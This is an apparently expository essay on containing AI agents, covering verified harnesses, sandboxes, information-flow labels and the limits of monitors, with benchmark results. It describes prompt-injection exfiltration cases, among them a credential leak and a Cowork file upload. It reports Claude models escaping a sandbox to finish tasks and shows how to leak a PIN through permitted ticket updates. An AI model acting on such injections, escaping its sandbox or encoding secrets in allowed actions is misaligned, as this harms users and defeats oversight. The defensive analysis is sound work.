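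A working harness has many details that don't matter to the policy, so Moon and Varshney use two descriptions of it. The abstract machine has only what the policy needs, and the concrete machine follows the harness's real operation. The concrete machine refines the abstract one under three conditions:

- The two machines start in matching states.
- For any step the concrete machine takes on an action, the abstract machine can take a step on the same action, with a matching event and a matching state afterwards.
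- If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching concrete step obeys the concrete policy.

By the soundness theorem, if the abstract machine obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions and the concrete machine refines the abstract machine, then the concrete machine obeys its policy whatever the model does.

The proof starts with any run of the concrete machine. The initial states match, and the step condition lets us build a matching abstract run one step at a time, using the same actions. Every abstract run is safe, so the policy condition implies that the concrete run is safe too. As in the unwinding theorem for noninterference, conditions on single steps are enough to prove a result about whole runs.

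The strongest argument for containment rests on this theorem. Whether a model is incompetent, hijacked, or brilliant and working against its owner, it can only return values of type Action, and the proof covers all such values. Moon and Varshney compare the harness to a nuclear reactor's control rods, which drop under gravity when active control fails. Training and monitoring, by contrast, make bad actions less likely. Anthropic reports that attackers got past one of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, in about 0.1% of single attempts on a prompt-injection benchmark, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

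The theorem is about events in a model of the harness. To apply it to the world, Moon and Varshney assume that every external effect available to the agent goes through the typed interface and appears as an event. This assumption, which they call effect exclusivity, plays the same role as complete mediation and sound requests in Zhang and Zhang's proof. People must also trust the policy, the definitions of matching states and events, Dafny itself and the small piece of code that passes the model's actions to the harness. The proof does not cover faults in the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified harness inside an ordinary sandbox.

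### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines that represents an agent as a graph of steps. They verified the loop that moves the agent from one step to the next, using an interface with four types of action. The policy allows the agent to read only files inside its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny compiled the verified code to Python. When they gave the Python code a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

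Language models wrote the specifications and proofs. A model that can see the code may write a "safety property" that merely describes what the code does, so Moon and Varshney hid the code from the model while it wrote the property. The specification then had to be valid Dafny, and two deliberately broken versions of the proof had to fail, one with its main content removed and one with a plausible mistake added.

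They ran this pipeline four times on two agents, comparing results with the code hidden and visible. Dafny accepted every final proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through an agent's graph. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens.

One of the accepted specifications left the agent's document reads unchecked, although the agent was supposed to open only documents on an approved list. The template for the safety property had a list of tool calls but no list of documents. With the code hidden, the model recorded document reads as tool calls, so the property did restrict them. With the code visible, the model treated documents and tool calls as different things and left the tool-call list empty. The property "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" was then true because there were no recorded tool calls.

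The sabotage tests missed this because they covered a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose another test to confirm that each list in the property can contain something during a run. Anyone relying on such a proof should ask for an example of an action that the property forbids and the harness refuses.

The policy also can't be more detailed than the events it's defined over. PocketFlow's tool limit checks whether a tool is on the list, so the proof doesn't cover what an approved tool does once it starts.

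In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), the agent must supply the proofs instead. In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent under a contract that limits total spending to €2,000, including fees, and allows the passport to go only to the consulate. Before each tool call, the agent must prove that the call will respect the contract in every outcome that the tool's formal description allows. A small program checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is valid.

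This suits limits such as a total budget, because the agent can choose any combination of payments that it can prove stays within the budget. The people who write the contract don't have to list safe payments in advance. As with Moon and Varshney's proof, the guarantee holds even if the agent is hostile, but it depends on isolation and accurate descriptions of the tools. The contract doesn't protect against anything it leaves out.

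### How a shell tool empties the bound

Suppose the firm wants its assistant to run A's software tests, so it adds a shell, a tool that executes any command the assistant types, and names it "run". "Run" is on the approved list, and the harness doesn't distinguish one call to it from another. A command that runs the tests therefore obeys the tool policy, and so does one that deletes A's backups or emails them to a stranger.

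The proof about the harness is still correct, but it guarantees almost nothing about effects. In Zhang and Zhang's chain, Req(a) for a call to "run" must include everything the command might do. If the monitor cannot narrow this set, the firm must either refuse the tool or put nearly every possible effect in K.

A monitor that inspects commands can't always predict their effects exactly. A command can start a program that deletes the backups if some long calculation finishes, and predicting whether it will finish in every case would mean solving the halting problem, which no program can do. Zhang and Zhang recommend overestimating the effects instead, which is safe but means refusing some harmless commands. Approving commands by name is unsafe, as shown by the attack that smuggled secret keys out through "ping".

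The firm has two better options. It can replace the shell with narrow tools, such as one that runs A's test suite with no network connection and no access to the backups. Or it can keep the shell and run the whole agent inside an environment that limits what any command can reach.

### Bounding effects at the edge of the machine

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) takes the environment approach. It runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine, and a monitor checks everything that leaves through the machine's file and network channels. A third channel carries the user's task in and the agent's reply out. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent has just written all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file operation or network request. If the assistant uses its shell to delete A's backups, the deletion has to cross the file channel, where the monitor can stop it.

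Hempel and colleagues give three guarantees, which they call confinement:

- Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- Nobody outside ever observes an effect that the monitor refuses.

Kairos's guarantees hold even if the agent is fully hostile, provided that the machine has no other channels and that the host and monitor work correctly. Kairos also lets through traffic to and from the model provider and treats it as internal, which assumes that the provider isn't working with the attacker. The guarantees don't cover covert channels.

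Confinement gives the monitor control over every effect but doesn't determine which ones to release. A written policy releases some effects, refuses others and holds the rest for a reviewer, which can be a person or a second language model. While an effect is on hold, the agent carries on with a temporary copy of the files or a stand-in reply. For example, an agent following a stranger's setup guide might install a hook, a small program that runs whenever someone saves a change to the code. Many hooks are harmless, so Kairos holds this one instead of refusing it. When the agent later saves a change, the hook tries to send out a private key, the policy refuses the request and the reviewer discards the hook.

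On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 629 prompt-injection cases, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% with GPT-4.1 as the agent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. A stricter version that refused everything the policy didn't clearly allow stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 42.7% of the tasks. On another benchmark, where the attacker rewrote its injections after each failure, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

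These figures measure the policy and the reviewer. AgentDojo simulates its tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues connected the decision software to the simulation and had no virtual machine boundary to test. To avoid tailoring the policies to known attacks, they also left out rules that refuse an effect outright, so the reviewer could have released anything put on hold. A firm that wants a fixed limit on effects needs refusal rules, because the reviewer can't override them.

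In the full system, the checks added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 to each network request, which is very little compared with the time a language model takes to respond. The larger drawback is that the monitor, at the edge of the machine, receives only a path or a web request, without the tool name and labelled arguments that would help explain what the agent is doing. Some rules that are easy to write for tools therefore can't be written at this level, and the reviewer has to decide those cases.

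### Containment in Anthropic's products

Anthropic runs its agents in three kinds of environment. In the company's chat product, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, the coding agent, works on the developer's machine in a sandbox that lets it read files and write within the workspace but blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork is for office workers who may not be able to judge a shell command. Its original version ran entirely inside a virtual machine with access to little of the user's computer beyond a chosen folder. Anthropic later moved the agent loop outside so that Claude could still respond if the virtual machine failed to start, but kept code execution inside.

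The limits can be specific. Cowork can open a folder for reading and writing but not deletion, which would protect A's backups from removal, though presumably not from overwriting. A firm boundary also reduces the need for supervision. Adding the sandbox to Claude Code cut permission prompts by 84%.

An internal exercise in February 2026 showed why Anthropic puts restrictions on the agent's environment ahead of defences in the model. A researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a routine task. Its setup steps included an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences in the model rely on detecting departures from what the user wants, but here the user had submitted the instruction. A sandbox that blocked the outgoing request or kept the credentials out of reach would have prevented the leak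 regardless of who wrote the prompt or why.

Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026) describes how Anthropic applies the same idea to agents that companies run unattended. The harness and the stored credentials stay outside the sandbox where the agent's code runs. When the agent makes a supported request, a proxy outside the sandbox attaches the credential, so the code never handles it. Customers can also restrict the agent to a list of network hosts. For example, an agent that repairs failed software builds might need to reach only the site that stores the code and the one that supplies its packages.

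Moon and Varshney are right that a proof about the harness doesn't weaken as models improve, but if one of its premises is false, a more capable model is more likely to discover that. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish an assigned task. It has also found that its own additions to widely used isolation software fail more often than that software does. In one set of flaws, Claude Code read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so an attacker's code could run before the user agreed.

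The most instructive failure involved Cowork's list of approved network addresses. The list had to include Anthropic's service, since Claude can't run without it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could give Claude hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the list.

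The designers had approved the address so Cowork could call the model, but it also accepted uploads to anyone's account. The requested effects, as the proxy represented them, were therefore narrower than the realised ones. Anthropic replaced the check with one that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, and it now treats approving an address as permitting every function available there. In the firm's ceiling, "may contact the tracker" would likewise have to include everything the tracker's interface allows, from posting a comment to deleting an issue.

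## Why a bound on effects does not keep secrets

Suppose the firm restricts the assistant to reading A's files and setting one ticket on the public tracker to "open" or "closed". A proof like those in the previous section guarantees that the assistant never has any other effect, so it can't write a comment, upload a file or change another ticket.

An agent whose effects are bounded can still publish A's secrets. Suppose a stranger plants an instruction telling the agent to set a ticket to "open" if A's contract has a penalty clause and to "closed" if it doesn't. The monitor allows either request because both effects are within the bound, and the stranger learns one bit about the contract by looking at the ticket.

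### From one bit to a PIN

A's files might also contain the four-digit PIN for A's office alarm. Identifying one of the 10,000 possible PINs takes 14 yes-or-no signals, since log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3. The assistant converts the PIN to 14 binary digits and updates the ticket once for each, using "open" for 1 and "closed" for 0. The PIN 4271 becomes 01000010101111. If the tracker keeps a history of updates, the stranger can collect all the digits in one visit.

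In general, if the ceiling leaves k visible choices at each step, n steps can distinguish up to kⁿ secrets, or n log₂ k bits. A tighter ceiling makes k smaller, but even if closing the ticket is the only public effect left, the assistant's choice to close it or leave it open can reveal one bit. Limiting the number of updates only slows the leak. With at most three updates a day, the ticket can have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 histories each day, so four days are enough to leak the PIN (15⁴ is 50,625).

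Butler Lampson described this difficulty in 1973 as the confinement problem. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), which extends his setting to AI agents, recounts the original example. A customer gives confidential data to a service program, and the program's owner receives a copy of the bill but must not receive the data. The owner needs the bill, so nobody can block it, but a dishonest program could hide the customer's data in it, for instance in the last digits of each charge. Access control can restrict who receives the bill but cannot stop the program from encoding data in its figures.

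### Why no single run shows the leak

It wouldn't be enough for the firm to buy a better monitor, even one that could inspect the contract, the ticket and every step in between, as the following three assistants show. Each reads A's contract and then sets the ticket.

| Assistant | Ticket if there is a penalty clause | Ticket if there isn't | Noninterference at ∅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | open | open | holds |
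| Always closed | closed | closed | holds |
| Leaking | open | closed | fails |

Suppose a test examines one run at a time, approves an assistant if every run it can produce passes, and rejects it otherwise. There are four possible runs, since the contract either has the clause or doesn't and the ticket ends up either open or closed. The two harmless assistants produce all four between them. To reject the leaking assistant, the test must fail one of its runs, but one of the harmless assistants can produce that same run, so the test rejects that assistant too.

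More information about the run doesn't help, because the argument holds even if the test has all of it, including the secret. The test still lacks evidence of what the same assistant would have done with a different contract.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, supply the general theory. They call a set of runs a trace property, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of such sets, so it sorts whole systems into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Write S for the set of runs a system can produce. Containment needs one run at a time, while noninterference at level n needs two:

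Containment: for every π in S, Effects(π) ⊆ K

Noninterference: for all π and π′ in S, if in(π) ~ₙ in(π′), then out(π) ~ₙ out(π′)

Here in(π) and out(π) are the inputs and outputs of run π. Any collection of runs taken from several contained systems is contained, but a collection taken from several secure systems may not be secure, as the leaking assistant shows.

Besides secrecy, Clarkson and Schneider mention service level agreements as guarantees of this kind. For example, one slow reply doesn't show whether a promise about average response time has been kept. Noninterference is a 2-safety hyperproperty, a fairly manageable kind whose violations can always be demonstrated with two finite runs.

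The distinction affects the tools engineers use to write and check specifications. Standard temporal logics, which describe how a system behaves over time, can't express many hyperproperties because they can refer to only one path at a time. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) notes this limit and presents two logics, HyperLTL and HyperCTL*, that can refer to several paths at once, with a prototype checker for part of HyperLTL.

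### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that watches a single run can enforce many rules about that run. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies a gate that examines each tool call before it happens. Ray wants the gate to be sound, meaning that no violation gets through, and transparent, meaning that it never blocks or alters an action in a run that complies with the rule. A gate can be both for exactly the safety rules whose permitted histories it has enough memory to recognise. A safety rule here is one that a run can break only at a definite point, after which no later action can undo the violation.

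Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments. A gate can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by keeping a running total, and it can stop all messages after the user revokes access. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to allow or block the payment before the confirmation exists. Blocking the payment would interfere with a run that was going to send the confirmation, and allowing it might let through a run that never sends one.

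These results assume that the gate gets correct answers to factual questions, such as whether an email contains personal data. Ray treats fallible judges separately. Even with perfect answers, the gate can't guarantee secrecy, because secrecy isn't a rule about single runs. *Safety versus Secrecy* (1999) had already pointed out that, for ordinary programs, safety properties may have monitors that are both sound and complete, but secrecy has none.

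Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, apply the same reasoning to AI agents. In their main example, a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a meeting time and lets it share which slots are free. One of the busy slots may be an ordinary meeting or a confidential job interview. The assistant offers slot 10 in the first case and slot 11 in the second. Both slots are free, so the user's permission covers either offer, but the choice between them reveals why the user is busy.

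Their rule requires the assistant to make the same offer in any two runs that have the same public inputs and the same free slots. This is noninterference with an exception for the information the user agreed to share. A single run always satisfies the rule because it can only be compared with itself. A monitor that watches single runs and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run, so it catches no violations.

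The result follows almost immediately from defining a false alarm as an objection to a run that satisfies the rule on its own. Designers can use it to see what detection will require. Pandey and colleagues list three options: tolerate false alarms, audit the agent offline on samples from different situations, or compare runs while the agent is working.

A monitor can be completely sound if false alarms are acceptable, because it can block every disclosure once the agent has read anything the user didn't agree to share. The label checks in the two-client example work this way. Their rule, "no public write after reading A's files", is an ordinary safety rule, so a gate can enforce it. If the assistant can learn about A's files only by opening them, its comments before then can't depend on them, and the rule allows no public comments afterwards. Every assistant that obeys the rule therefore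 satisfies noninterference at ∅. But the rule also stops the always-open assistant, which reads the contract and ignores it. A monitor that checks one run at a time has to block such harmless runs to be sound.

Some problems that span several actions can be detected without comparing runs. In another experiment, Pandey and colleagues gave an agent a calendar task in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Without a guard, the model Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose reduced this only to 20. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked nothing in the harmless control runs. Ray's gate can enforce this kind of rule because the total depends on only one run.

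### The same judge with one run and with two

Pandey and colleagues also tested whether language models would do better as judges. They wrote ten versions of the scheduling leak and showed each of nine models every version three times, one action at a time. Eight models never blocked the leak. The other, Kimi K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 trials, but it also did so in 1 of 30 trials with no leak, so it probably hadn't detected the leak. All nine models blocked an obvious injected request to forward data in every trial, so they didn't miss the leak simply because they were lenient.

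The same models then received both runs together. Eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17. Pandey and colleagues report this paired test only for leaking pairs, so it doesn't show how often the judges would flag harmless ones. A live monitor would also lack the second run, because the user has only one real calendar and somebody would have to run the assistant again on an altered copy. None of the six defences that Pandey and colleagues surveyed, including FIDES, makes such a comparison. They based the survey on published designs and did not run the software.

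Comparing runs is harder if the agent makes random choices. A careful assistant that picks a free slot at random and a leaking assistant can both offer slot 10, so one offer isn't enough to tell them apart. More samples give stronger evidence, but no finite number is enough to reliably distinguish every possible leaking agent from a careful one, because their probabilities may be arbitrarily close.

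Prevention avoids this difficulty. If the part of the assistant that writes the offer receives only the list of free slots, it can't reveal why the others are busy. Pandey and colleagues liken this to secure multi-execution, an older technique that runs a program once for each security level. This approach requires an extra run and gives up any improvement the hidden information might have made to the answer.

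### Checking the program before it runs

Agents often write programs, so the firm could also try to judge each program from its code before letting it run. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that this approach has limits too. He considers a gatekeeper with one list of rules for admitting programs and another for rejecting them. Each verdict must rest on finite evidence that a machine can check. He asks whether the two lists together can judge every program correctly.

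A gatekeeper can prove that a program breaks a rule such as "never delete the backups" by running it until it deletes them, but no procedure can clear every program that obeys the rule. As with shell commands, the obstacle is the halting problem, because no procedure can recognise every calculation that will never finish.

For confidentiality, Pérez-Acle shows that both sides fail. He considers programs that hold one secret bit and publish a sequence of numbers, and he calls a program confidential if the complete sequence is the same for both values of the bit. Two constructions give the result:

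- The program runs a calculation and publishes the secret bit if it finishes. The program is confidential exactly when the calculation runs forever, so the gatekeeper can't always confirm that a program is confidential.
- The program publishes 0 at once if the secret bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it runs the calculation first and then publishes 0. The program leaks exactly when the calculation runs forever, so the gatekeeper can't always confirm a leak either.

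The second construction works because a missing output counts as a difference. Pérez-Acle notes that the classification would be different for another kind of observer. If only finished runs count, as in termination-insensitive noninterference, the gatekeeper can confirm any leak by running the program with each secret until two runs finish with different outputs. The first construction still works, so even under this weaker definition no set of checkable rules can clear every secure program and reject every leaking one.

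Neither result prevents the firm from proving that one particular harness keeps secrets, or from using a cautious list that admits only programs of a recognisably harmless kind. Such a list rejects some programs that would have been fine, and it can reject most of them. Pérez-Acle classified every machine with three, four or five states in a simple model and tried the crude rule "admit only machines that never publish anything". The rule admitted 35.3% of the confidential machines with three states but only 10.9% of those with five.

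A time limit makes every case decidable, since the gatekeeper can run the program with each secret for the full time allowed. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for roughly the whole time limit on some programs. A cutoff also creates a new kind of false alarm, because a program may publish the same endless sequence in both runs but faster in one. In tests on random programs, these false alarms didn't become rarer with longer limits, though they affected fewer than 0.4% of the confidential programs. Missed leaks disappeared once the limit reached 128 steps. The impossibility therefore matters most for programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, which a hijacked agent might write.

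### Whether containment is weaker than noninterference

Zhang and Zhang call containment "strictly weaker than non-interference". Their example is an agent that discloses a secret by reading it under one permission and sending a message under another.

The example shows that containment doesn't imply noninterference. But containment isn't strictly weaker, because noninterference doesn't imply containment either. Suppose the ceiling allows the assistant only to set the ticket.

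| What the assistant does | Containment | Noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| Always sets the ticket to "open" | holds | holds |
| Sets the ticket according to A's contract | holds | fails |
| Always deletes the tracker | fails | holds |
| Deletes the tracker if A's contract has a penalty clause | fails | fails |

A system can meet both guarantees, either one alone, or neither, so one guarantee does not imply the other. Deleting the tracker every time does damage but reveals nothing, as does deleting A's backups in every session. A system therefore needs both labels to enforce noninterference and a bound on its effects.

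"Strictly weaker" is correct for one kind of bound, a limit on what an agent can read. Zhang and Zhang's permissions can set such a limit because they cover reading as well as changing things. If an agent may read only data labeled at or below c, everything it can read is identical in any two starting states that look the same to an observer at level c. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, or with identical probabilities if it makes random choices, so the read limit guarantees noninterference at observer level c.

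The guarantee extends to levels above c, because states that look the same from a higher level also look the same from c. It doesn't extend to any other level.

| The agent may read up to | Noninterference holds for observers at |
|---|---|
| ∅ | every level |
| {A} | {A} and {A, B} |
| {B} | {B} and {A, B} |
| {A, B} | {A, B} only |

The last row guarantees nothing useful, because Carol, at {A, B}, may see all the files anyway. The ticket assistant belongs in the second row. It never reads B's files, so it can't reveal them to Alice, but it can reveal A's files to Bob or to a stranger. The guarantee from a read limit at {A} is therefore strictly weaker than full noninterference, which covers every level and so includes everything the second row guarantees.

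A read limit must cover every way data can reach the agent. If the assistant opened B's contract last week and kept notes, the limit must also keep those notes out of the session, because they are as much B's data as the contract is.

### Computations with no effects

A ceiling on effects also keeps secrets from an observer if it allows no effect that the observer can see, because the agent then has no visible choices with which to encode a secret. Such a ceiling on the whole assistant would stop it from answering bug reports. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the ceiling only to the parts of a program that work with secrets.

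A sandbox may reasonably allow an agent to read a private file and to contact the company that runs its model. If the agent sends the file to that company, the sandbox doesn't prevent the leak, because it allows both operations and doesn't track the data that flows between them.

In the TACIT system, the agent writes short programs in Scala 3 instead of calling tools directly, and the compiler checks each program before it runs. A program can affect the outside world only through capabilities, which are values such as a handle for a file or a network connection. The compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function can use. A function that can use none is called pure. It can compute a result from its input but can't write a file, send a message or change the ticket.

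Secrets arrive inside a type called Classified, which has three operations:

- *reveal* returns the contents but requires a special permission, which a cleared user may have and the agent doesn't.
- *map* applies a pure function to the contents and returns the result, still classified.
- *aggregate* combines two classified values into one classified pair.

Suppose A's contract is a classified value and the assistant has a capability called ticket. The compiler treats these two lines differently:

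```
contract.map(text => text.contains("penalty"))
contract.map(text => if text.contains("penalty") then ticket.open() else ticket.close())
```

The compiler accepts the first line, which produces a classified true-or-false value. It rejects the second because the function uses ticket and so isn't pure. The assistant can't get around this by using the first line's result to choose the ticket's state afterwards, because an ordinary "if" needs an ordinary true-or-false value, and only *reveal* can unwrap the classified one. The program can make decisions based on the contract only inside *map*, where it can't perform effects. This restriction blocks the implicit flow that explicit secrecy allows.

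### The three properties the language needs

Odersky and colleagues identify three properties that a programming language must have for this to work.

Capability safety means that a program can't forge a capability or drop the requirement to have one. Without it, the agent could give itself permission to call *reveal*. Full Scala has features that allow this, such as unchecked conversions between types, so TACIT compiles the agent's code in a "safe mode" that forbids them.

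Capability completeness means that every effect relevant to safety needs a capability, except a few that the system contains while the program runs. If a program could print to the screen without a capability, a supposedly pure function could print the contract. Errors are among the exceptions because preventing every crash in advance would be impractical. A function could leak information by deliberately crashing when it finds a penalty clause, so TACIT catches the error and turns it into an ordinary value, which it can classify like any other.

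Local purity means that the language can require a particular part of a program to use only certain capabilities, or none, while the rest of the program may still have effects. This lets *map* require a pure function even though the same assistant posts replies elsewhere.

The agent's own model can also leak secrets, since anything in its context can influence a later action. TACIT therefore never puts classified text there. If the agent prints a classified value, it receives only a row of asterisks, while the user sees the real text on a separate display. For work that needs a language model, such as summarising a contract, the program sends the text to a second, trusted model and gets back a classified summary. The agent can save the summary in a classified file without seeing it. But it can't change its plan in response to the summary, which rules out tasks where the next step depends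 on the document.

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets. They ran 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, plus 11 malicious requests from the user, or 131 trials per model. With the secrets classified, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed any. Without that protection, Claude kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax in 91.6%, and MiniMax complied with 8 of the 11 malicious requests. The protection didn't make the agents less useful. Claude completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without, although Odersky and colleagues think time limits in their setup may partly explain the lower figure.

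The test counted a leak only when secret text appeared in the agent's output, so it would have missed a PIN encoded in ticket updates. The argument that such leaks are prevented depends on the compiler's rules. Machine-checked proofs cover the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues say a further proof is needed to show that safe mode provides the properties they rely on.

Purity also prevents only leaks through effects. A pure function can still leak through timing, for example by taking longer when the contract has a penalty clause, and Odersky and colleagues exclude timing and termination from their guarantee. Nor can the compiler check what outside programs do once they start. If the firm lets the assistant run one, it is again relying on a list of approved commands and needs to sandbox the program.

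## Enforcing labels inside an agent

TACIT keeps secrets away from the agent's model. If the firm wants an assistant whose model reads the clients' files, the harness must keep a context label that covers everything the model has read and check it before each tool call.

### Five tool calls

Suppose Carol asks the assistant to find out why A's software keeps crashing and to save its notes in A's folder. Her request contains no client secrets, so the context label starts at ∅.

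| Step | Tool call | Context label before | Check | Context label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Post "We're looking into it" on the tracker | ∅ | ∅ ⊑ ∅, allowed | ∅ |
| 2 | Read A's crash log | ∅ | none | {A} |
| 3 | Save notes in A's folder | {A} | {A} ⊑ {A}, allowed | {A} |
| 4 | Read B's crash log, in case B has the same fault | {A} | none | {A, B} |
| 5 | Save longer notes in A's folder | {A, B} | {A, B} ⊑ {A} is false, **refused** | {A, B} |

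The assistant uses the same tool on the same folder in steps 3 and 5. The harness blocks step 5 because the model has read B's log since step 3. It would block the step even if the notes never mentioned B, because it can't trace which parts of the context the model used.

The two reads need no check here because both logs are on the firm's own server. A web search needs one because it sends the search terms outside the firm, so searching for a line of A's code discloses that line. Microsoft suggests deciding when a tool can run from the annotations it can carry under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A read-only tool that stays within a closed system can always run. A tool that reads from the open web can run only if its arguments are public, and a destructive tool may always need a person's approval.

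Someone also has to label the sources. GitHub's MCP server can now label files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Microsoft has published a gateway that adds labels for servers that supply none, but each tool needs its own labelling function and a policy.

### The planning loop in FIDES

FIDES separates the part of the agent that chooses the next step, called the planner, from the loop that carries it out. The planner receives the latest message and returns one of three actions: query the model, call a tool or finish. In the design by Costa and colleagues, the loop then labels whatever comes back:

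- The model's reply gets the join of the labels on everything in the query.
- A tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool may read. Anything the tool may write gets the same label.

The rule for written data preserves labels between sessions. If the assistant saves notes in a joint folder while its context is labeled {A, B}, the notes still have that label when the assistant opens them a week later.

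Each tool call has one label for the decision to make the call and one for each argument. In the notation of Kolluri and colleagues, these are ℓ and ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, and the tool's policy sets a limit on each. The loop runs the tool only if

ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

Kolluri and colleagues say that two policies are enough for most practical cases. The trusted-action policy requires the decision to act, and any argument that needs to be trusted, to come from a trusted context. The permitted-flow policy requires every recipient of the data to already have permission to read it.

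Tools with serious effects, such as deleting a file, use the trusted-action policy. Tools that send data out need to satisfy only one of the two policies, so a trusted context can override the check on readers. Suppose Carol asks the assistant to email Bob a progress report and it attaches A's contract by mistake. If the assistant has read nothing untrusted, the email goes out. Costa and colleagues assume that a disclosure made in a trusted context is intentional, which is reasonable if prompt injection is the only worry. A firm with competing clients should require both policies, although this will block more emails that Carol meant to send.

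### Hiding tool results from the planner

Reading one bug report from a stranger makes an ordinary agent's context untrusted, and the agent then can't take any consequential action for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by checking the label on each part of a tool's result. If adding a part would raise the context's label, FIDES stores that part in a variable and gives the planner's model only the variable's name. The model might receive an email's date, with a variable name in place of the body. It can pass that name to another tool, and the harness fills in the real text when the tool runs.

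How much the planner must learn depends on the task:

- To copy a bug report into A's folder, the planner only has to pass the variable along.
- To save a summary, the planner sends the variable to a second model, called the quarantined model, which has no tools. The summary goes into a new variable.
- To open a ticket if the report describes a crash, the planner has to know whether it does. The quarantined model can answer true or false, and the planner then looks at that answer alone.

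In 2023 Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which splits an agent's work between two models. The planning model uses tools but doesn't read untrusted text. It relies on a quarantined model, which has no tools, to read and summarize that text. An injected instruction can still corrupt the summary, perhaps by making it empty, but it can't change what the agent does with the summary.

The planner in FIDES can also open a variable and read everything in it, which raises the context label. A true-or-false answer from a stranger's report is untrusted too, but it can carry only one bit. FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted true-or-false answer while refusing untrusted text. This exception is a form of endorsement. Garby and colleagues object that, in any given run, a reviewer can't tell whether a value accepted this way is harmless or a real leak.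 Costa and colleagues did not use the exception in their tests.

### Why integrity gets the stronger guarantee

Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for its own planning loop that holds whatever tools the agent has. FIDES guarantees noninterference only for integrity. For confidentiality, it guarantees the weaker property of explicit secrecy, which doesn't cover what the agent's choice of actions reveals.

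The trusted-action policy limits how untrusted data can affect the decision to make a consequential call. If the model is deterministic, the same consequential calls go ahead in any two runs that differ only in untrusted data. While the data stays in variables, the planner's model receives the same text in both runs and makes the same calls. If it opens a variable, it does so in both runs, and the harness then refuses every consequential call.

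The permitted-flow policy limits only the data being sent. Suppose the assistant has read A's contract and holds two public bug reports, 14 and 15, in variables. It emails Bob report 14 if the contract has a penalty clause and report 15 if it doesn't. Bob may read either report, so the harness allows either email, but the choice reveals to him whether the contract has the clause.

A limit on the decision would stop this leak by blocking any email to Bob once A's contract was in the context, but Costa and colleagues rejected that rule as too restrictive. They could also have hidden secret files in variables, as TACIT does in effect, but the planner would then have had to work without reading them. In the FIDES tests, only untrusted data went into variables.

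### FIDES on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Kairos, simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. The version that Costa and colleagues used in 2025 has 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker plants instructions in data the agent will read. Each test pairs a user task with an injection task from the same environment, and a program checks whether the agent completed each one.

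With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. Twenty succeeded against a defence that starts by asking the model to discard any tools it won't need. With policy checks on, no attacks succeeded against the basic agent or FIDES. These counts leave out cases that AgentDojo scored wrongly, such as attacks it counted as successful even though the policy had blocked the tool call.

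AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task used it. No attack in the test could therefore arrive through data wrongly labelled as trusted, as one could in a real system. The result of zero successful attacks shows that the policies work when the labels are right.

The checks also blocked useful work. The table gives the percentage of user tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

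| Environment | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was on average 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's. FIDES did not beat the basic agent on travel tasks, because the policies let most travel tools run in an untrusted context, so hiding data only made the work harder. With o1, an early reasoning model, the average advantage grew to 16 points, and FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

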